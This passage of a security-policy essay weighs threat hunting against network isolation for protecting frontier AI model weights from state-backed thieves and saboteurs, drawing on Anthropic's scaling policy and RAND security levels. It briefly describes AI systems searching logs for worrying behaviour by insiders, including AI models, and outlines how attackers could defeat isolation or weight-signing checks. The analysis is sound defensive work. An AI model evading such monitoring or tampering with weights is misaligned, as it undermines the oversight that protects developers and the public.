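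Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on December 2, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models that can automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research, be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make anyone, even a group backed by a "top-tier" state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not promise to reach that level alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that kept them alone might fall behind.

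RAND's level 4 may be too low for that recommendation. RAND meant it to stop most of the standard operations of leading cyber powers, but defending against a state that made stealing a particular model a top priority would require level 5. Anthropic partly accounts for this by adding that security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime.

Anthropic plans something close to large-scale hunting, though it does not call it that. By January 1, 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI models. This goal, which Anthropic calls having "eyes on everything", is public and Anthropic will grade itself on it, but it is not a binding commitment. Central records would help with several problems hunters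 face, including missing logs and logs that an intruder can edit. AI systems' results in tests so far make it much less certain that they can search so many records without missing a skilled spy.

### Government hunters on company networks

A company that faces a foreign intelligence service may want help from its own government. US government teams already hunt on networks they do not run. The Department of Homeland Security hunters whom Maxam and Davis interviewed hunted mostly for other organisations, and CISA and the Coast Guard together searched a critical-infrastructure operator's network.

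The main argument for such hunts at AI companies is that a government may know things the companies don't. It may have secret intelligence about which tools a foreign group is using or which companies the group has targeted. It can also compare evidence from different victims. An unfamiliar connection at one company may look like an administrator's mistake, but the same connection at three competitors in the same week would be much more suspicious, and no single company could see that pattern. Another argument is that much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on the public, so a company may spend less on hunting than the public would want.

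The objections are serious:

- **Privacy.** Government hunters might come across evidence unrelated to any intrusion, in customers' prompts or staff records, and pass it to police or immigration officials.
- **Trust.** The same government may regulate the company, buy from it or want to use its models for spying. Foreign customers might leave if they learned that US officials could search the company's systems.
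- **Secrecy.** Officials may be unable to explain why they are looking for a particular trace, so the company cannot judge how much a match means. An agency that held the records of every leading AI company would also be an attractive target itself.

Another difficulty is that RAND's own list for level 4 bars third parties from ever accessing the weights or the protected machines that hold them. Government hunters would have to work from copies of the logs, or the company would have to make an exception and accept the risk.

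One compromise is for the agency to send queries, the company's staff to run them, and the agency to see only the matches. That would protect most of the company's data and works well for known traces, but it works badly for open-ended searches, in which hunters choose each query after seeing the results of the last. The Homeland Security hunters found the intruders they gave as examples through manual searches, so the compromise would give up much of what government hunters seem to do best. A company could instead let a few officials search on its premises, record every query they run, and have them agree in writing beforehand to use the findings only to deal with the intrusion.

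### Detection or isolation?

Security specialists disagree about whether detection or isolation matters more against the strongest states. People who favour detection expect such a state to get in. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If RAND is right, a company that spends everything on keeping intruders out will have nobody looking for those who get in, and they may stay for years.

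People who favour isolation reply that finding a thief afterwards does not undo the theft. A company has to protect its weights every day because a thief needs to copy them only once. RAND points to a leading model from Meta, and perhaps another from Mistral, that leaked and could not be recalled. On this view, keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them is better than hiring more hunters.

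A simple calculation suggests that hunting and isolation make each other more useful. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a company's ordinary network in a given year. Without isolation, it needs 20 days to reach and copy the weights. With isolation, only one intruder in four succeeds, and it takes 200 days. Suppose hunters also have the same chance of finding the intruder each day. The table shows the chance that the state gets the weights.

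| | No hunting | Hunters find half of intruders within 122 days | Hunters find half within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without isolation | 50% | 45% | 31% |
| With isolation | 12.5% | 4% | 0.1% |

The 122 days are the median time to discovery in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. The other numbers are invented. With that median discovery time, hunting alone prevents only about one theft in ten, which supports the case for isolation. With isolation in place, the same hunters have ten times as long to search, so they prevent about two thirds of the thefts that would otherwise succeed.

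The calculation overstates the benefit of hunting, because Mandiant's median leaves out undiscovered intruders and repeated searches may keep missing the same intruder. If half of the intruders used methods that the hunters could never detect, the 4 percent in the table would rise to about 8 percent, and isolation would still provide most of the protection.

Isolation can fail too. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reached equipment on a network with no internet connection. RAND cites reports that a human agent helped to plant it and that it spread through hacked suppliers. An AI company would have to bring new software, training data and hardware into an isolated network, and any of these could carry an attack. If the company relied on isolation and stopped hunting inside the network, an intruder who got in could stay there undetected.

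Isolated networks also take time to build. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that, after its first discussions, it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. It postponed its research on them so staff could work on a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the meantime. By October it had built prototype environments to learn how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on equally strong physical security.

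Anthropic's change of plan is modest evidence that isolation is more practical than it first seemed, although prototypes are much easier to isolate than a whole company's research. Until a company has isolated its weights, it has to rely more on egress limits and on finding intruders early. It makes sense to start by isolating copies that few people use, such as backups and retired models, while hunters concentrate on the training cluster and inference servers.

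### What an intruder can still do

How much a hunt can save depends on what the intruder has already done.

| When hunters find the intruder | What eviction can still save |
|---|---|
| After entry, but before reaching the weights | The weights and most of the company's secrets |
| While copying the weights | The part that has not left yet |
| After copying the weights | Later models, research secrets and customers' data |
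| After altering a model or its training data | The integrity of the model, if the company has clean copies |
| While waiting to disrupt a training run | The training run |

A thief who is stopped halfway through copying a model's weights may still get more than half of their value. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. A company should therefore try to find intruders while they are still collecting passwords on staff laptops, and hunters should spend more time on the routes that lead to the weights than on the theft itself.

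An intruder who stays after stealing one model may be able to steal more. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every four months. An intruder who remained for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM campaign, could steal the current model and three later ones. Evicting the intruder after a month would not recover the first model, but it could protect the other three. The stolen model would also lose some of its value as better models appeared, although it would keep any dangerous abilities.

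Hunting has a clearer advantage against tampering than against theft. Theft is complete once the copy leaves, but a hidden change to a model usually has to stay unnoticed until someone relies on the model. If hunters find the change in time, the company can restore a clean version. Thiergart warns that covert sabotage may degrade a model only gradually, and could set a company back substantially before anyone recognised the cause. Researchers might spend months looking for a mistake in their own methods, while a hunter who compared the training code and data with protected copies might find the sabotage sooner.

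Some preventive measures work by giving people time to notice tampering. At level 4, RAND requires at least 24 hours between someone proposing a change to the code that controls access to the weights and the change taking effect. An intruder who had taken over two employees' accounts could not use them to propose, approve and deploy a malicious change overnight. The delay only helps if someone looks at the change before it takes effect, so hunters could check every pending change with its supposed author.

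Automatic checks can cover much of the rest. Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies that a model's answers really come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic to detect alterations. The signatures have revealed one extremely rare fault, which turned out to be harmless. The system can therefore pick up small discrepancies in real traffic, but it has not been publicly tested against a state attacker who knows about the signatures. That attacker might steal the signing key or alter the model before the company records which weights are genuine. Hunters would then have to look for signs of access to the key or the training cluster.
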